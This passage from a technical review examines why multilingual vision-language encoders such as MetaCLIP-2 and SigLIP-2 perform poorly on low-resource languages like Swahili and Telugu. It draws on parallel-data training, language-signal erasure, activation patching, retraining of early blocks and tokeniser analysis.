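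Parallel text worked much better for an older type of model, which matches text to images and picks from fixed answers. In *Investigating the Effect of Parallel Data in the Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Manea and Libovický (2025) replaced a model's English text encoder with a multilingual one. They trained the new encoder to give each translated sentence the same internal representation as the English original. On MaRVL, the true-or-false test with two images, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

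| Text used to train the new encoder | Average over five languages (%) | Swahili (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated sentences from the same task | 69.5 | 68.1 |
| Human translations that resemble captions | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Machine-translated captions | 63.3 | 65.4 |

English text alone gave an average of 55.7%, and human translations on any subject gave 61.4%. Whether the text resembled the task therefore mattered more than whether a human had translated it. Among caption-like sentences, human translations did better on average, but in Swahili the difference was only half a point.

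Manea and Libovický also varied the number of languages, with 5,000 sentence pairs in each. Average accuracy barely changed, from 66.3% with five languages to 66.7% with 20 and 66.3% with 40. As in *Centurio*, extra languages did little harm. Adding more text in the same language helped more than adding other languages. Accuracy in Swahili was 64.2% with 5,000 Swahili pairs, 65.9% when four other languages were added, and 66.9% with 25,000 Swahili pairs. For Berber, one of the languages in their wider tests, their sources had no sentence pairs.

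## MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2: where in the text encoder the gap arises

Training experiments show which data help a low-resource language. To find out what goes wrong inside a model that lacks those data, Han and colleagues examined two trained contrastive encoders, MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2. They measured how often each model picked the right caption for a photograph out of 1,000 captions from XM3600.

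MetaCLIP-2 averaged 78.1% in six high-resource languages (English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean) and 44.1% in five low-resource ones (Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Swahili and Telugu). SigLIP-2 averaged 63.3% and 21.7% in the same two groups. MetaCLIP-2's low-resource scores ranged from 22.1% in Swahili to 64.7% in Bengali, and SigLIP-2 scored only 5.2% in Telugu.

"Low-resource" here means rare in web image-text data, since the five languages come from the low-resource group in the WebLI-100B experiments. Hindi and Bengali therefore count as low-resource, although they have plenty of written text. The study leaves out Maori, the rarest language in that group, because machine translation into it was too poor for a later part of the work.

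### Erasing the language signal

Both text encoders are stacks of blocks, 24 in MetaCLIP-2 and 27 in SigLIP-2. Each token has a state, a list of numbers that every block updates using the states of other tokens. The state at one position at the end of the input summarizes the whole caption. After the last block, an output projection turns this state into the vector that the model compares with images.

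The caption's language can also be identified from the output vector. For both models, a simple classifier picked the correct language out of 13 more than 99% of the time, compared with 7.7% for guessing. Han and colleagues also found that averaging the vectors of six captions of the same photograph, one per high-resource language, raised MetaCLIP-2's score from 78.1% to 95.5%. This suggests that part of each vector encodes the language and interferes with matching captions to images, and that averaging cancels that part out.

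To test this, they used LEACE, which makes the smallest change to the vectors that leaves a linear classifier (one based on a weighted sum of the numbers) unable to identify the language. The classifier's accuracy dropped to between 3% and 5%, but low-resource retrieval hardly changed, from 44.1% to 43.0% on MetaCLIP-2 and from 21.7% to 21.6% on SigLIP-2. Removing random directions had about the same effect on retrieval. A second method, which removed up to 128 directions, also changed low-resource retrieval by no more than 1.5 points.

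The language signal that a linear classifier can find therefore does not cause the models' poorer performance on these languages. A more complex signal might still contribute. The researchers trained a neural network to erase it, but the test was inconclusive because a new classifier could still identify the language at least 65% of the time and retrieval got much worse.

Averaging probably helps on XM3600 because the captions are not translations of one another, so six of them contain more details about a photograph than one. On Flickr30k-200, where the captions are translations of the same originals, averaging raised MetaCLIP-2's high-resource score by only 5.6 points.

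### Replacing the summary of a Swahili caption

Han and colleagues then used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another run. On MetaCLIP-2, the procedure for Swahili was:

1. Run the English caption of a photograph through the text encoder and save its summary state after 21 of the 24 blocks.
2. Run the Swahili caption of the same photograph through the same 21 blocks.
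3. Replace the Swahili summary state with the saved English one, leaving the states of all the other Swahili tokens as they were.
4. Run the result through the last three blocks and the output projection, and compare the output vector with the images.

Retrieval in Swahili rose from 22.1% to 69.1%. The table shows the averages for all five low-resource languages when the replacement is made three blocks before the projection in both models.

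| Summary state | MetaCLIP-2 (%) | SigLIP-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.1 | 21.7 |
| From the English caption of the same photograph | 73.4 | 66.6 |
| From an unrelated English caption | 7.7 | 5.2 |

States from unrelated English captions ruined retrieval, so not just any English state helps. Random numbers of the same overall size also ruined it, so the improvement doesn't come from simply disturbing the model. The replacement doesn't have to be English, since a French caption raised Swahili retrieval to 78.7%, and an average of all six high-resource states raised it to 88.0%.

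The position of the patch matters too. The projection uses only the summary state after the last block, so replacing that state would give the English result. Three blocks earlier, the model can still mix information from the Swahili tokens into the summary state. Replacing the state of a token in the middle of the caption at this earlier depth raised MetaCLIP-2's low-resource average by only 5.5 points.

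However, the controls do not rule out that the model is matching images using only the English caption. MetaCLIP-2 scored 69.4% with the English captions alone, almost exactly the patched Swahili score, so the Swahili words may have contributed nothing. If so, an unrelated caption would ruin retrieval because it describes a different photograph. In Bengali, the patched score of 79.3% was higher than the score with either the English or the Bengali captions alone, so there the model seemed to combine the two.

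In *Changing the Script Is Not Recovering the Answer*, Nonesung, Siwathammarat and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem in generative VLMs. They asked questions in Thai about passages shown as images, and patched in the final state from the same question in English. With Qwen3-VL 8B, 43% of the answers that had been completely wrong now at least partly matched the correct English answer. With a state from an unrelated English question, only 4.4% did, although much of the output still switched to Latin letters. The state from the matching English question changed the language of the reply and could also have supplied the answer.

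The patching results indicate that much of MetaCLIP-2's failure happens before the last three blocks, as the text encoder builds a summary from the Swahili words. Those blocks and the image encoder work well when they receive a good summary. The experiment does not show that the text encoder captured the meaning of the Swahili words.

Patching near the start of the text encoder had almost no effect. In MetaCLIP-2, patching after five blocks raised the low-resource average only from 44.1% to 45.5%. The summary probably contains little of the caption's meaning at that depth, and the later blocks then build that meaning from the Swahili tokens.

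### Retraining the first few blocks

In everyday use, Swahili captions don't all come with matching English ones, so Han and colleagues tried to improve the encoders themselves by retraining only the first four blocks of MetaCLIP-2 and the first three of SigLIP-2. They machine-translated a million English captions into the other ten languages. For each caption, they averaged the original encoder's output vectors across all 11 languages, then trained the blocks to bring each translation's vector closer to this average and keep it away from the averages of other captions. The training used no images and took about five hours per model on one data-centre GPU.

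| Language | MetaCLIP-2: before (%) | After (%) | SigLIP-2: before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 64.7 | 69.0 | 30.2 | 42.7 |
| Filipino | 39.9 | 52.7 | 26.9 | 45.0 |
| Hindi | 49.4 | 52.9 | 33.6 | 38.5 |
| Swahili | 22.1 | 42.1 | 12.4 | 35.7 |
| Telugu | 44.3 | 52.0 | 5.2 | 31.9 |
| Low-resource average | 44.1 | 53.7 | 21.7 | 38.8 |
| High-resource average | 78.1 | 79.8 | 63.3 | 68.6 |

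Retraining raised the low-resource averages by 9.6 and 17.1 points without lowering the high-resource averages. Patching had raised MetaCLIP-2's low-resource average much further, to 73.4%, because it gave the model the content of an English caption for each photograph. The retrained model had to work out the content from the low-resource caption alone, so the patched score is not a fair target for retraining.

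Retraining SigLIP-2 improved its accuracy on low-resource languages only when the training data included them. Retraining on just the six high-resource languages made the model better at languages such as French and German, but its score on low-resource languages such as Swahili and Telugu fell from 38% to 16% on a smaller test. Retraining on all 11 languages raised the low-resource score to 49%.

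The gains held on Flickr30k-200, where low-resource retrieval rose by 8.4 points on MetaCLIP-2 and 20.4 on SigLIP-2. Better caption matching evidently did little for question answering, since the low-resource average on CVQA rose by only 1.8 points on MetaCLIP-2 and not at all on SigLIP-2.

The same training also raised the low-resource average on three other encoders, from 6.6% to 43.8% on AltCLIP, from 32.4% to 50.0% on mSigLIP, and from 38.5% to 48.8% on NLLB-CLIP-L. Before retraining, NLLB-CLIP-L, whose text encoder comes from a translation system, had the smallest gap between high- and low-resource languages, at 16.8 points.

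These results show that the first blocks are a practical place to repair the encoder. Whether those blocks caused the problem remains unclear, because the researchers did not compare them with later blocks. Improving the first blocks may compensate for weaknesses in the later ones.

### Web data, scripts and tokenisers

Han and colleagues also measured the distance between each language's summary states and the English ones for the same photographs, after the first few blocks of the original encoders. They compared these distances with each language's share of web pages in WebLI-100B, which they used as a stand-in for the encoders' training data.

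| Language | Share of pages (%) | Distance from English: MetaCLIP-2 | SigLIP-2 | SigLIP-2 retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 8.214 | 7.08 | 6.54 | 64.1 |
| German | 3.869 | 7.50 | 6.63 | 33.7 |
| Chinese | 3.544 | 8.67 | 8.10 | 63.8 |
| French | 3.354 | 7.02 | 6.70 | 78.2 |
| Korean | 2.519 | 8.76 | 8.46 | 74.0 |
| Hindi | 0.267 | 9.22 | 8.82 | 33.6 |
| Bengali | 0.113 | 9.18 | 10.49 | 30.2 |
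| Filipino | 0.111 | 9.02 | 6.89 | 26.9 |
| Swahili | 0.046 | 9.58 | 7.21 | 12.4 |
| Telugu | 0.036 | 9.70 | 9.55 | 5.2 |

Languages with more web pages tended to be closer to English. The Spearman correlation between page count and distance from English was −0.88 on MetaCLIP-2 and −0.64 on SigLIP-2. With only ten languages, the SigLIP-2 result narrowly misses statistical significance at the 0.05 level (p = 0.054). Languages with more pages also tend to have better-quality text and better tokeniser coverage, so the correlation can't show which of these matters.

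On SigLIP-2, the distances also follow the writing system. All five languages in the Latin alphabet are closer to English than any of the other five. Swahili is closer than Korean, yet SigLIP-2 scored 12.4% in Swahili and 74.0% in Korean, so distance from English this early in the text encoder is a poor guide to how well the model handles a language. By the last block, the correlation between distance and data share was stronger, at −0.79.

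Tokenisation may explain part of the difference between the two encoders. The five low-resource languages have token premiums of 1.19 to 1.44 with MetaCLIP-2's tokeniser and 1.59 to 2.83 with SigLIP-2's, and SigLIP-2 did worse in all five. At most 0.3% of captions in any language exceeded the encoder's length limit, so overlong captions were not the reason.

German is a counterexample. Its token premium on SigLIP-2 is only 1.31, lower than for any of the five low-resource languages, yet SigLIP-2 scored 33.7% in German, about the same as in Hindi. Retraining raised the score to 43.8% without changing the tokeniser. A lack of data doesn't explain the low score either, because more web pages are in German than in French, in which SigLIP-2 scored 78.2%. The German captions were not unusually hard, since the older mSigLIP scored 86.3% on them. The cause is probably specific to SigLIP-2 or to how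 the test fed German text into it.

Han and colleagues state that they located a failure in trained encoders but did not explain its origin. The amount of data, the tokeniser and the way the encoder learns are all possible causes, and only controlled training runs could separate their effects.

Experiments on text models suggest that data and tokenisation can both contribute to the gap. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared separate models, each trained on between 5 and 1,000 megabytes of text in a single language. Models trained on more text had more similar internal representations of the same sentences. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) varied the tokeniser. In the early-to-middle layers, representations in different languages were much more alike with a tokeniser built for 5 languages than with one built for 419. In the later layers, similarity was high with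 both, so an early difference between languages does not have to last.

### Inside generative models

Studies of generative VLMs partly agree with these findings, but they mostly cover languages with plenty of text. *Language-Specific Layer Matters* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined older models such as LLaVA 1.5 and found that languages activate different neurons mainly in the early layers. In deeper layers, the active neurons increasingly overlap with those for English.

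They then retrained only the first five of the 32 layers in LLaVA 1.5 7B's backbone to translate questions about images into English. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 44.4% in Arabic and from 42.4% to 51.9% in Turkish, while English fell from 64.7% to 64.2%. Training randomly chosen layers or all layers worked less well. The work on MetaCLIP-2 and SigLIP-2 did not include this comparison, which supports choosing early layers for repair.

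On M5-VGR, Hindi accuracy rose from 38.1% to 56.9%, which is not far above chance.

In a text-only model, patching also helped in the middle layers. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, took 148 reading questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but not in Italian. Replacing one middle-layer state with its English counterpart corrected 68.9% of them. To rule out copying of the answer letter alone, they also tried states from unrelated English questions with the same answer letter. For 41.2% of the questions, only the matching English state worked. This is better evidence than patching the final layer, but the matching state could still have contained part of the solution.

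Newer generative models also seem to represent which language a text is in largely separately from what it means. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions of the same images in ten languages, including Thai, Hindi and Malay. Using the internal state for a description in one language, it identified the matching description in another about 98% of the time. Subtracting each language's average state made matching descriptions stand out much more clearly from mismatched ones.

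In InternVL3.5 14B, shifting representations slightly from a language's average towards the English average made the model answer every Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese prompt in English. The language signal therefore affects what a text-generating model writes, whereas erasing it from a contrastive encoder's output changed little.

Small differences between languages can also grow as a generative model writes. Zheng and colleagues found that InternVL's states drifted further from its English states when it wrote its own descriptions than when it was given a fixed translation. The share of mentioned objects that were not in the image rose from 1.4% early in the descriptions to 6.6% near the end. Small corrections at every step reduced one measure of such errors by 13.8%.

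Generative models can also fail when combining images and text. *CLAIM* (2025) traces an example in which LLaVA 1.5 converted both the image and a Chinese question into English-like concepts in its middle layers, and attributes this to image-text training mostly in English. *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge* (2026) proposes that the meaning of an image emerges in layers too late to help align different languages.

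For text inside images, the main difficulty may come earlier, in recognising the letters. In the Thai tests by Nonesung and colleagues, Qwen3-VL 8B scored 0.338 out of 1 when it had to read the passage from an image. It scored 0.851 when it also received the passage as text, so it could answer most of the questions in Thai.
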